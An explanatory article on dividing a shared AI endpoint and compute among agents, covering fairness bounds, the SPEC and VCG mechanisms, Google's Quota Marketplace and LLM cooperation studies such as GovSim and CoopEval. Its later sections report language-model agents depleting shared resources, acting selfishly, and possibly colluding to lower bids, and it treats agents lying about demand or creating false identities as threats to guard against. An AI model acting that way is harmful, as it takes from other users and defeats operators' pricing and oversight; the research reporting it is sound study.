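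They don't, because they arrive unevenly. A given agent has no urgent request with probability 1 − 1/n, so nobody has one with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, and the endpoint sits idle. It serves a request in all other rounds, so the share of ideal utility that agents can get on average is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

For four agents, this is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 0.68. The endpoint is idle in 32% of rounds, and it loses as many requests as it has idle rounds, because several requests arrive together in other rounds. The limit is 0.75 for two agents and 0.65 for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, as the number of agents grows.

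The next question is how close an agent can get when the others may be trying to harm it. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer showed that an agent can secure half of its ideal utility in an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid in credits. Randomised bids later raised this to 0.59. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, reached 0.625 with simpler rules. Each agent either asks for the item or doesn't, and the allocator picks a winner at random among those who ask. If k agents asked, the winner pays

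(8/3) × k/(k + 1)

credits, which is about 1.33 if it was alone and 2.13 if all four asked.

The formula works because it charges agents for the harm they do to others. Suppose A has 250 credits for 1,000 rounds and asks only in the quarter of rounds it values most, about 250. The others have 750 credits in total. If k of them ask in the same round as A, A loses with probability k/(k + 1), and the same factor sets their price. They can't tell in advance when A will ask, so to block it they must ask just as often in the rounds when it stays out. If A's average chance of losing is s, the others pay an average of (8/3)s credits per round in the 750 rounds when A stays out, or 2,000s in all. They have only 750 credits, so s can't exceed 3/8, and A wins at least 5/8 of the rounds it asks for, or about 156.

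This holds as long as A has credits left. If A runs out, it has spent its 250 credits at an average of at most 1.6 per win, so it has also won at least 156 times.

According to Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, Csóka's results from 2025 and 2026 imply the full limit, apart from a loss that becomes negligible over many rounds. This largely settles how much of its ideal utility an agent can secure when requests can't wait.

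### SPEC

Most jobs at the endpoint can wait a little. B's test run is still useful in ten minutes, though perhaps not tomorrow. The Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensator (SPEC), which Lin, Onyeze and colleagues published in October 2026, extends these guarantees to jobs that wait. In each period of their model, every agent receives one job, a single server can run one job, and each unserved job then expires with probability δ. Only the agent itself knows what its jobs are worth and how many are waiting.

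An agent considers a job high-value if it ranks in the top 1/n of that agent's own jobs, so for four agents, the top quarter. In each period, SPEC does the following:

1. Each agent in turn reports how many high-value jobs it has waiting.
2. For every other agent, SPEC estimates how much this report reduces the number of high-value jobs that agent can expect to have served. It adds the result to an account for that pair of agents. A report that helps the other agent reduces the balance.
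3. If an agent's balance towards any other agent is above a limit, SPEC suspends it by treating its report as zero until the balance falls.
4. SPEC picks an agent at random from those that reported at least one job, and that agent runs its best job. If nobody reported any, the server stays idle.

The accounts are easiest to follow when jobs can't wait. Suppose A reports first. Before A reports, each of the other three agents can expect to have 0.171 high-value jobs served in this period. That figure drops to 0.105 if A reports a job and rises to 0.193 if it reports none. Reporting a job therefore adds 0.065 to each of A's balances, and reporting none subtracts 0.022, a third as much. An honest A has a high-value job in one period out of four, so its balances stay around zero. If A claims a job every period, it eventually reaches any limit, and after that it has to report no job in about three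 periods for each one in which it claims a job.

When jobs can wait, the harm extends into the future, since an agent with five jobs in its queue will compete for several periods. SPEC estimates this harm by running two simulations with the same random arrivals and expiries. One starts from the number the agent reported, and the other from a number drawn at random as if the agent were honest. The estimated harm to another agent is the difference in how many of its jobs are served. Because jobs expire, the two simulations soon reach the same state, and SPEC can stop there. It doesn't require the values of anyone's jobs, because a new job is by definition high-value with probability 1/n. The computation per period grows only with the square of the number of agents.

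### Why the guarantee survives collusion

The theorem concerns an agent that reports honestly and runs its best job whenever SPEC picks it. Write v for its ideal utility per period and T for the number of periods. Whatever the other agents do, its expected total is at least

λvT − error

Here λ is the largest share of ideal utility that a fully informed planner could guarantee every agent, whatever their values. The error grows roughly as √(nT), so it becomes small compared with vT over a long run.

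The idea comes from the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism of Csóka and colleagues (2023), which draws on work by Safronov. In the original mechanism, an agent whose report lowers what another can expect pays the other the difference in real money. An honest agent's service and compensation together are always worth what it could expect at the start, however badly the others behave. SPEC replaces the payments with balances and limits, which requires showing that uncompensated harm stays small.

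An honest agent's reports do no harm on average, whatever has happened before. Other agents therefore can't push it over its limit by flooding the queue, and it reaches the limit only through unusually bad luck. Each of them can harm it by at most the limit plus the harm from one last report. Colluding doesn't help them, because harm is recorded separately for each pair of agents. If B helps C, that doesn't reduce the harm recorded for B against A.

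In the earlier case without waiting, run over 10,000 periods, A's ideal is 2,500 high-value jobs, and an informed planner could serve about 1,709 of them. Chance alone moves an honest A's balance by about 4, so a limit of 15 would almost never affect it. The other three agents could each make A lose at most 16 jobs, or 48 in all. A can therefore count on about 1,660 jobs even if the other three act only to hurt it.

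Waiting raises λ because jobs left over from a crowded period can fill an idle one later. For four agents over a long run, λ works out as follows:

| Chance that a waiting job expires in each period | Share of ideal utility |
|---|---|
| 100% | 68% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 1% | 95% |

Lin, Onyeze and colleagues prove that the share approaches 1 as the chance of expiry approaches zero, provided the system runs long enough.

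The theorem doesn't guarantee that honesty is always an agent's best choice. If only an eighth of D's jobs have any value, under the rules D still reports its top quarter, half of which is worthless. By reporting only the useful jobs, D would shorten the queue for everyone, including itself. That deviation does no harm, but other deviations might.

SPEC also leaves the server idle whenever nobody reports a high-value job, even if ordinary jobs are waiting. Without waiting, this happens in 32% of periods with four agents, and Karma would use those periods. An operator could probably let agents run ordinary jobs then, since this takes nothing from high-value work, but the theorem doesn't cover this change.

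### What the guarantee assumes

Giving each period to a single agent suits a server that runs one job at a time, but it would waste much of the capacity of a model server that runs requests in batches. Jobs that need several periods in a row are also harder to handle. An earlier credit auction for such jobs secured half of ideal utility, the most that auction can guarantee. Lin, Onyeze and colleagues expect their method to carry over to other systems that are easy to simulate and whose past states soon stop affecting them, but they haven't proved it.

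**Independent values.** If a product breaks, many of A's customers may write at once, and A may have urgent requests in every period for hours. Under SPEC, this looks the same as lying. With the numbers above, A's balances would reach the limit of 15 after about 230 such periods, and from then on A could claim only about one period in four, just when it needs the endpoint most. A higher limit would give A more time but would also let the others do more harm.

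Values can also rise together, for example before a shared deadline. In the extreme case, all four agents have a high-value job in the same quarter of periods and none in the rest. If jobs can't wait, the endpoint can serve only one job in four, so the agents average 25% of their ideal utility instead of 68%. No allocator could do better, so an operator who had promised 68% could not deliver it.

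**A fixed set of agents.** Suspension, like any delayed penalty, doesn't deter an agent that is about to shut down. Such an agent can run up its balances to the limit and leave. One agent doing this causes little damage, but an operator that admits ten short-lived agents a day risks it ten times a day. Every arrival also changes n, the number of agents, and therefore what counts as a high-value job for everyone.

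**No false identities.** Protection from collusion doesn't help if D registers as several agents, the same trick that defeated equal shares per agent. SPEC still guarantees A a share of the ideal, but the ideal is now smaller.

A user can also erase its record by rejoining under a new name. SPEC's accounts start at zero, and Karma gives a newcomer the average balance of the existing users. In the three-user example, user 1 has 6 credits before the fourth round. If it left and rejoined as a new user, it would have 9, the average of the other two balances. Both schemes therefore need accounts tied to verified owners.

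## Allocating by price

SPEC estimates the harm that agents do to one another and suspends those that do too much. An operator can instead charge for the harm, in money or credits, and let each agent decide whether a request is worth the charge.

### A charge equal to the harm

In the load game, a token is worth 1 − X/1,200 units at a total load of X, so each extra token from A lowers the value of every other token by 1/1,200 of a unit. At the best load, B, C and D together send 450 tokens a second, so each extra token from A reduces their combined value by 450/1,200, or 0.375 units. The corrective charge is therefore 0.375 units per token, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

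Suppose the operator charges p per token. If A sends x tokens a second while the others send T, A's return is

x(1 − (x + T)/1,200) − px

which is largest at

x = (1,200(1 − p) − T)/2

With p = 0.375, the first term in the bracket drops from 1,200 to 750. If all four agents follow this rule, each sends a fifth of 750, or 150 tokens a second, compared with 240 without the charge.

The charge restores the full 300 units of value but leaves each agent worse off. Each earns 75 and pays 56.25, which leaves 18.75, compared with 48 before the charge. To make the agents better off, the operator has to return the money. If each agent gets back a quarter of everything collected, it recovers a quarter of its own payments, so the charge is effectively 0.281 and each agent sends 172.5. Splitting each agent's payment among the other three keeps the full charge in effect, and all four end up with 75.

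The operator also has to base the charge on the harm at the best load, which differs from the harm it can measure today. At 240 tokens each, the harm is 0.6 units per token, and a charge of 0.6 would cut each agent's load to 96. If the operator measures again and adjusts the charge each time, the load moves to 182, then 131, and approaches the best load of 150. A roughly correct charge still preserves most of the value. If the four agents split into sixteen workers, the correct charge rises from 0.375 to 0.469, but keeping it at 0.375 preserves about 291 of the 300 units, compared with 66 under no charge.

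### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

To set the corrective charge, the operator must know how much delay harms the agents. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), each agent states what its request is worth, and the allocator serves the combination of requests with the highest total stated value. Each agent then pays the value that the others lose because it takes part, which removes its reason to lie.

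Suppose each agent's job is useless unless it gets all the tokens it needs, and the endpoint serves 1,200 tokens a second.

| Agent | Tokens a second needed | Value of the job | Served | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 10 | Yes | 7 |
| B | 400 | 7 | No | 0 |
| C | 400 | 4 | No | 0 |
| D | 800 | 12 | Yes | 11 |

Serving A and D yields 22 units, the most possible. Without A, the allocator would serve B and D for 19 units. When A takes part, the others get D's 12, so A pays the difference, 7. Without D, the allocator would serve A, B and C for 21 units. When D takes part, the others get A's 10, so D pays 11.

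VCG is strategyproof because D's report affects whether D is served, but not the price it pays if served. If D's job were worth only 10 units and D claimed 12, D would pay 11 and lose 1.

Live schedulers seldom use VCG, partly because it charges different prices for tokens served at the same moment. In the example, A pays 7 units for 400 tokens, while D pays 5.5 for every 400. Sivan and colleagues, who considered VCG for Google's internal chip market, warn that such prices are hard for users to understand. VCG also takes a lot of computation, because the allocator has to find the best combination of jobs once with everyone included and once more for each winner, with that winner left out. When there are many jobs of different shapes, finding even one of these combinations can take too long.

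VCG also fails when agents collude. If B and C each claim that their jobs are worth 12 units, the allocator serves A, B and C instead. B and C then pay 2 units each for jobs worth 7 and 4, A pays nothing, and the total true value falls from 22 to 21. A single owner who controls both B and C could do the same.

### Bidding for a share

Dividing capacity in proportion to declared demand failed because agents could declare more at no cost. In 1997, the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a rule that keeps the proportional division but makes agents pay what they declare. Each agent submits a bid, the price per token is the sum of the bids divided by capacity, and each agent gets as many tokens as its bid buys at that price.

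Suppose all four agents could use the entire endpoint, and a token is worth 3 units to D and 1 to each of the others. If they treat the price as fixed, each raises its bid as long as a token is worth more than the price. The price rises to 3, D gets all 1,200 tokens, and the total value is 3,600 units a second, the highest possible. Kelly proved that agents who treat the price as fixed always reach the highest total value.

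D has a reason to bid less, though, because a higher bid raises the price of every token it buys. If D takes this into account, it bids 756 units, and the others bid 108 each. The price is then 0.9, D gets 840 tokens, and A, B and C get 120 each. No agent can do better by changing only its own bid. The total value is 2,880 units, or 80% of the maximum.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, prove that when agents foresee their effect on the price, the allocation still achieves at least 75% of the maximum total value. The worst case occurs when one agent values capacity about twice as much as each of many others. That agent gets half the capacity, and the others share the rest.

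The bound requires at least two agents. Each agent's value for capacity must never be negative and must rise smoothly as its share grows, with each extra token adding no more value than the one before. Johari and Tsitsiklis extend the bound to networks and to users who need several resources at once. If the operator can add capacity at a rising cost, the loss can be larger, but *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* bounds it at 34%.

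Jobs that fail unless they get 400 tokens a second don't meet these conditions, because the 400th token is worth far more than the first. The proof also requires bids and benefits to be measured in money. If each agent instead has 300 credits that expire tonight, all four bid everything and get 300 tokens each, whatever their needs. The total benefit is then 1,800 units, half the maximum. So agents can't use credits to show urgency unless they can save them for something else they value.

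### How Google's Quota Marketplace works

Computer scientists have proposed markets for computer time since the 1960s. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, a market that sold idle time on networked workstations and treated currency as a form of priority. At HP Labs, Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues built *Tycoon*, a market for shared clusters. They objected that allocating by fixed weights gives users no way to show which of their jobs matter most.

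Google's Quota Marketplace, which Sivan and colleagues described in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It divides several hundred thousand AI chips among teams that train models, and several thousand people use it every day. Previously, planners assigned chips to business units and teams every quarter or half-year.

The market works as follows:

1. Google groups teams into pools, one for each business unit, and gives each pool a market weight that fixes its total purchasing power.
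2. The pool's administrators give each team a steady income of credits.
3. Teams put their jobs in a queue in order of priority. A bidding program goes down the queue, estimates what each job will cost and works out how much the team should bid for each type of chip. Teams can set a maximum price for a job, but most keep the default settings.
4. About once a minute, the market finds the lowest price at which demand for each type of chip doesn't exceed supply. Each team gets the number of chips it wants or the number its bid can buy, whichever is smaller.
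5. Every five minutes, the system charges teams for the chips they occupied.

The demands used earlier for the endpoint (100, 250, 500 and 900 tokens a second) illustrate the fourth step. If all four agents bid 300 credits, the price is about 0.71 and they get 100, 250, 425 and 425 tokens a second, which is the max-min division. If D bids 900 credits instead, the price rises to about 1.36 and they get 100, 220, 220 and 660, which is the weighted max-min division when D has three times the weight of the others. The market therefore applies weighted max-min fairness in each round, with weights that the agents choose through their bids. D gets its higher weight by spending credits it could have used later.

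A pool gains no advantage over other pools by issuing more credits, because each credit is worth the pool's weight divided by the number of credits it issues per hour. If a pool has a weight of 600 and issues 300 credits an hour, each credit is worth 2 standard units. If it issued 600 an hour, each would be worth 1.

Giving one team extra credits makes every other team's credits worth less, because the pool's purchasing power is fixed. Any extra chips that team buys therefore come from other teams. Sivan and colleagues say that credits are not zero-sum, since an administrator can help one team without deciding which other team must give up chips, which does make the administrator's decision easier.

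Some pools also own chips from earlier purchases, and their teams pay less. If a pool owns 300 chips and buys another 100 at a market price of 2, it charges its teams 0.5 for each of the 400, just enough to cover the purchase.

Google simplified the market by setting one worldwide price for each type of chip, because separate markets at each site had few buyers and unstable prices. As a result, in about 10% of cases a team gets a quota but finds too few free chips at the site its job needs. The market also prices only the AI chips and allocates processors, memory and network capacity in proportion to them. This works as long as the chips are the main bottleneck, so a cluster with several bottlenecks would need something like DRF. If the market breaks down, the scheduler keeps using the last valid quotas.

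### What the deployment showed

Sivan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the same popular type of chip in a market pool and a conventional one. Each pool had hundreds of thousands of chips. Jobs occupied 93% of the market pool on average, compared with 75% of the conventional pool. Opportunistic jobs, which use spare chips without a quota, took up 5.67% of the market pool and 33.5% of the conventional one.

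The market also used chips that had previously been held in reserve for surges in customer traffic, as well as chips that arrived before their official delivery date. It could add and return these chips within minutes, and over ten weeks they added at least 25% to its capacity. When Google introduced a new type of chip, teams in the market pool took up the chips almost as fast as they arrived, while use in the conventional pool lagged. The new chip's price started low and rose close to that of a comparable older one.

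This evidence comes from the operator, and several of the charts have no absolute scale. Google didn't assign teams to the pools at random, so differences between the teams may explain part of the gap in occupancy. Occupied chips also aren't necessarily doing useful work, as the British operators in the FAIR-Compute interviews pointed out. Opportunistic use fell partly because the market turns spare chips into quota, and jobs on those chips no longer count as opportunistic. Still, an 18-point difference in occupancy across pools of this size is hard to dismiss, and the rapid uptake of new chips suggests that users respond to prices.

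### What the theorems assume

Sivan and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the market is Pareto efficient over time, even when requests differ in value. Suppose another division made C better off and nobody worse off. C's new chips would cost more than C spent, since otherwise C would have bought them. The other agents' new chips would cost at least as much as those agents spent. The new division would therefore cost more in total, which is impossible because the chips and their prices are the same.

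The proof assumes that chips are always scarce and that agents know their future demand and future prices, spend their credits as well as possible and have no effect on prices. Agents at a small endpoint do affect prices. In the earlier two-period example, C's tokens are worth 3 units each in the first period and 1 in the second, while D's are worth 1 and then 3. If both have the same budget and ignore their effect on prices, each spends its whole budget in its more valuable period and collects 3,600 units.

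But if C is the only bidder in the first period, it can win all the tokens with a tiny bid and save its credits for the second. When both agents plan ahead like this, each spends three quarters of its budget in its better period and a quarter in the other. Each then collects 3,000 units, less than 3,600 but more than the 2,400 it would get under max-min fairness.

Under the fairness theorem, a team that pays at most f times the average price gets at least 1/f of its fair share of chips. A team that pays 25% more than average would therefore get at least 80% of its fair share. Sivan and colleagues observed that long-run average prices paid varied less than moment-to-moment prices, but they published no figures for individual teams. A team whose deadlines always coincide with everyone else's would pay more and get fewer chips.

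### Abuse of the market

Google caps a team's bid at a set multiple of its income, which stops the team from saving credits for months and then spending them all at once. The team must also be able to sustain its bid for the next 120 minutes, so a team with 1,200 credits and no income can spend at most 10 credits a minute. Business units pay real money for their market power, so they have a reason not to ask for more than they need.

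One of the two remaining loopholes is that a pool can issue many credits, let its teams save them and then issue far fewer. Suppose a pool with a weight of 100 issues 1,000 credits an hour, each worth 0.1 standard units, and its teams save 10,000. If it then issues only 100 an hour, each credit is worth 1 unit, and the savings grow from 1,000 units to 10,000. Google could record the exchange rate at which it issued each credit, but then two credits in the same account could have different values. It could also shrink the balances, but teams would lose credits because of a decision they didn't make.

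The other loophole lets a team raise prices for everybody at no cost to itself. Teams bid for the chips they request but pay only for jobs that run. A team could submit a job that needs every chip of one type at one site and is set to fail as soon as it starts. The job probably never runs, but its bid still raises the price. Charging for quota would stop this, but honest teams would also pay when the scheduler couldn't place their jobs. VCG would stop it too, but would bring the complicated prices described above.

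For now, Google relies on a company policy against intentionally disrupting other teams. A market open to agents from many owners would need an enforceable rule, such as a deposit that the agent loses if its job fails immediately.

### Jobs that need several services

A market with one price per resource can fail when jobs need several resources at once. Suppose B needs the endpoint and a test machine, C needs the endpoint and a document store, and D needs the test machine and the document store. Each service has room for one job, and each job is worth 10 units. Only one job can run, say B's. The document store is then idle, so its price should be zero. The endpoint must cost at least 10 units to keep C out, and the test machine must cost at least 10 to keep D out. B would pay at least 20 units for a job worth 10, so no prices clear this market.

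*Real-Time AI Service Economy* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, March 2026) shows which structures avoid the problem. It represents services as a graph whose arrows show dependencies. The problem does not arise in a tree, where services branch out and never rejoin, or in a series-parallel graph, where chains and branches split and rejoin in an orderly way. In both, any two capacity limits apply either to separate groups of services or to groups where one lies entirely within the other. The limits in the example overlap instead, because each job shares one service with each of the other two.

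Lovén and colleagues prove that, for trees and series-parallel graphs, clearing prices exist and can be computed efficiently, and that bidding truthfully is an agent's best strategy under VCG. The proof also requires that agents buy ready-made bundles instead of separate parts, need at most one bundle per task, and value each task independently of the others. A budget shared between tasks breaks the last condition, so the result doesn't cover agents with a fixed number of credits or tokens, including Google's teams.

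For tangled graphs, one proposal is to have intermediaries manage the complicated part and sell simple bundles. In the example, an intermediary managing all three services could sell a single job slot, and a price of 10 would clear that market.

Six simulated experiments, with 1,620 runs in total, tested the theory. Agents generated tasks at random, and prices adjusted to demand on three tiers of computers. The table shows how many agents the market could handle before it deteriorated and how much prices fluctuated at high load. Fluctuation is measured by the standard deviation of logarithmic price changes.

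| Structure | Price volatility at high load | Agents before the market deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0 | No limit found up to 60 |
| Series-parallel | 0.112 | About 40 |
| Tangled | 0.273 | 20 to 30 |

At high load, the system dropped 49% of tasks with the tree and 99.8% with the tangled graph. This order fits the theory, but prices fluctuated for series-parallel graphs even though these have clearing prices. Prices that adjust step by step may therefore not settle even when a solution exists. The price in the tree never moved, although tasks arrived at random and about half of them failed, so it was probably not rationing anything.

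Another experiment supports this suspicion. A scheduler that used no prices and served the most valuable tasks first achieved a total value within 1% of the market's, and market prices were close to zero. All the simulated agents stated their values truthfully, so the scheduler already had the information that prices are supposed to reveal. Lovén and colleagues conclude that the market would have an advantage only if agents could lie, a case the study didn't test.

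Intermediaries reduced price volatility from 0.34 to 0.10 in a busy series-parallel system with 60 agents, but smoothing prices over time reduced it to 0.097 on its own. The intermediaries also reduced delay, largely because the simulation assumed that they used capacity more efficiently. So the experiments support smoothing prices more clearly than they support adding intermediaries.

Dividing capacity by trust level made prices less stable, even for simple structures, because each part filled up more easily. Google had a similar problem with separate markets for each site. An operator who wants stable prices should therefore avoid splitting a resource into many small markets.

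### Auctions inside one system

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses bidding to decide which agent works next on a shared task. Agents that consider themselves suited to the current step enter an auction with a fixed bid. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward. Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor 5 and a checker 6, and the finished task earns 10. The planner pays 3 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, the executor receives 6 from the checker, and the checker collects the 10. All three profit, so an agent can earn money by preparing the work for the next one. Variations of successful and failed agents replace those that run out of money.

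On a set of mathematics problems, the market's share of correct answers rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% for a single agent on the same model. On financial questions, the market averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent. It scored 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without new agents based on failed ones, so replacing weak agents seems to have contributed more than bidding.

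It is unclear whether such a market saves computing power. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the researchers have yet to compare it with a stronger single model at the same computing budget. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), a later market of small-model agents achieved 82% of the improvement that a larger model brought on a research task. The agents cost about a twentieth as much, or a tenth including the model that assessed their work.

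### Objections to agent markets

A market gives the most to whoever can spend the most. Inside Google this is deliberate, because the budgets reflect the company's priorities. For agents whose owners have no common priorities, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency. The proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose envy test requires that no user prefer another's bundle to their own, counting unspent money as part of each bundle. With equal budgets and the same prices for everyone, the outcome should pass, because each user could have bought what any other did. VCG can fail this test because its prices differ between agents.

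Equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and they warn that very frequent negotiation could widen the gap. Google gives every team the same bidding program. This would remove most of the advantage in bidding, but a capable agent could still choose better times to submit its jobs, and people without agents would still be left out.

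Prices can also move faster than people can react. Tomašev and colleagues point to the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have caused. Google's 120-minute rule prevents some of this volatility, but it limits how much a team can spend in an emergency. Even with the rule, the market interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed quotas do, but Google uses the market for training because most training jobs can tolerate interruptions. At the endpoint, A should probably have reserved capacity for its customers, while B, C and D bid for the rest and for whatever A isn't using.

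Agents that learn from repeated auctions might also discover that they all gain if they all bid less. In the proportional auction above, D bids 756 units and the others 108 each. If all four halve their bids, they get the same tokens at half the price, but the operator earns half as much and the price no longer reflects how scarce capacity is. An operator who uses prices to plan hardware purchases would then buy too little.

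Such an arrangement is fragile in a single auction because each agent can gain by raising its bid. If A alone raises its bid from 54 to 278, it gets 436 tokens instead of 120, and its net gain rises from 66 units to 159. In repeated auctions, however, the others can punish A by raising their own bids, so low bids may last. Tomašev and colleagues note that competition between fast trading algorithms can lead to cooperation as well as rivalry. How often learning agents would collude over computing capacity is unknown. Google published no data on it, and the agents in Lovén and colleagues' simulations didn't bid strategically.

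Rich or powerful agents might dominate the market over time. Qi and colleagues tested one version of this by adding an agent with access to every tool to a group of specialists. The new agent briefly multiplied, then fell back to a single copy while the specialists spread. But it had more tools, not more money, so the result doesn't show what a large budget would do.

Savings can have this effect even when incomes are equal. Suppose each agent earns 300 credits an hour and could use the whole endpoint. D saves for ten hours, during which the other three get 400 tokens a second each. In the next hour, D bids 3,000 credits while the others bid 300 each, so D gets 923 tokens a second and the others get 92 each. The other three have still had more than an equal share over the eleven hours, but that doesn't help A's customers who are waiting now. If the operator caps bids at three times hourly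 income, as Google's limit would allow, D gets 600 tokens a second and the others get 200 each.

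## Rules, monitoring and sanctions among the agents

Google can cap bids in its market because it owns the market and the chips. Suppose instead that agents A to D belong to four companies that share one account at the endpoint. The provider meters their tokens, but no company can slow down another's agent. The companies can restrain one another only through rules they agree on and enforce themselves.

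Hardin's herdsmen never talk to each other or agree on a rule. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom replied with cases of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had run for generations under their own rules. She compared them with others that had failed and identified eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share. Most of them translate fairly directly to software agents:

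| Ostrom's principle | What it requires at a shared endpoint |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A register that ties every agent and helper to a verified owner |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on whatever runs short, such as tokens per second for a queue or tokens per day for a budget |
| Users help to change the rules | One vote per owner, so that starting more agents brings no extra votes |
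| Monitoring | A usage log that every owner can read |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then a lower rate, then suspension, then expulsion |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A named arbitrator, agreed evidence and a way to reverse a penalty |
| Outside authorities accept the users' rules | A provider whose terms allow customers to set limits for one another |
| Several levels for large systems | Owners divide capacity among themselves, then each divides its part among its own agents |

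Ostrom's principles describe features that successful commons shared, which doesn't prove that adopting them makes a commons last. The users she studied also knew each other and couldn't easily leave, while an agent can return under a new name. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it accountable as they could an employee, so penalties have to fall on the agent's owner.

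### When restraint pays

Self-interested agents can follow such rules if they expect to meet again. Let c be what an agent gets per round when everyone holds back, d what it gets in a round when it alone breaks the limit, and p what it gets per round once the others respond by dropping their own restraint. With a discount factor of δ, restraint is worth c/(1 − δ) in total, and a breach is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays if

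δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

At the endpoint, c is 75 units, d is about 117 and p is 48, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.61. The discount factor can also represent the chance of another round. Restraint then benefits an agent only if it expects at least 2.6 rounds, including the current one.

This assumes that the others respond in the next round. If they take k rounds to notice, the agent collects the extra gain k times, and the threshold rises to the kth root of its original value. The threshold also rises with the number of agents, because each agent gets a smaller share of what restraint preserves.

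| Agents | Lowest δ if the others respond after 1 round | Lowest δ if they respond after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With four agents and a five-round delay in the logs, restraint benefits an agent only if it expects to stay for at least about 11 rounds, instead of 2.6. Faster logs can therefore make restraint worthwhile for agents that won't stay long.

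Permanent overuse is a crude penalty for a breach, because each punisher loses 27 units a round and one mistake ends cooperation for good. If the meter wrongly flags each of the four agents in 1% of rounds, the first false alarm comes after about 25 rounds on average. If A is instead suspended for a single round, it loses 75 units, which is enough to deter a breach if δ is at least 0.56. All the agents can then go back to 150 tokens a second.

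However, suspending A gives B, C and D a reason to accuse it falsely, because each gets 94 units instead of 75 while A is out. The evidence should therefore come from a meter that none of the agents controls, and A needs a way to appeal.

### GovSim

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could govern a commons by talking. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of one model share a resource, such as a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, for up to 12 months. Every month the agents privately choose their catches, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the stock collapses permanently if it falls below 5 tons. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock.

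The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how much to produce, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of a river.

Each model played every scenario five times:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 |
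| GPT-4 | 1 |
| Eight other models in the main comparison | 0 |

Most of the models that scored zero used up the resource in the first month, so each agent got about 20 units when it could have had 120 over the year. With only 15 runs per model, the order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

Piatti and colleagues then removed the monthly discussion for the four best models, and overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level, but they had no way to enforce them.

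After four GPT-4o agents had played for three months, a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate was 33%, compared with 53% in the original runs. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large harvest at first, and the others persuaded it to take less.

The most effective change was adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. Piatti and colleagues call this method universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the added sentence also includes the sustainable amount. Models choosing a harvest without a group discussion picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, so they may have needed the number more than the moral reasoning.

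An operator could tell agents A to D that they all lose if everyone sends more than 150 tokens a second. That should help an agent that misjudges the effect of its load, but it won't restrain one that knows it gains 42 units by being the only one to exceed the limit.

### Mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games for two or three players, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When a game lasted only one round, the newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always chose the selfish move. Only GPT-4o, the best model in GovSim, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

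Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation rational. Under repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record. A mediator acted for everyone who delegated to it, following a plan all players knew in advance. A contract set payments between players that depended on their moves.

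In the results, 0 means that everyone was selfish and 1 that everyone cooperated. The last column shows a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Mechanism | Average across all combinations of models | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
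| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

At the endpoint, a mediator could send 150 tokens a second on behalf of each agent if all four delegate, and 240 on behalf of each delegating agent if anyone stays out. If D stays out, its best option is to send 240 too, which gets it 48 units instead of the 75 it would get if all four delegated. Because the mediator responds within the same round, D gains by delegating even if it shuts down right afterwards.

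A contract could make each agent pay the others 0.375 units for every token above 150. This equals the corrective charge in the previous section and removes the gain from a breach. But someone must collect the payments under a contract, and a mediator must have control of the agents' requests. The companies would be creating part of the central authority they lacked, although on terms they had chosen.

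Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. On the same scale, Claude averaged 0.56 under contracts, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated.

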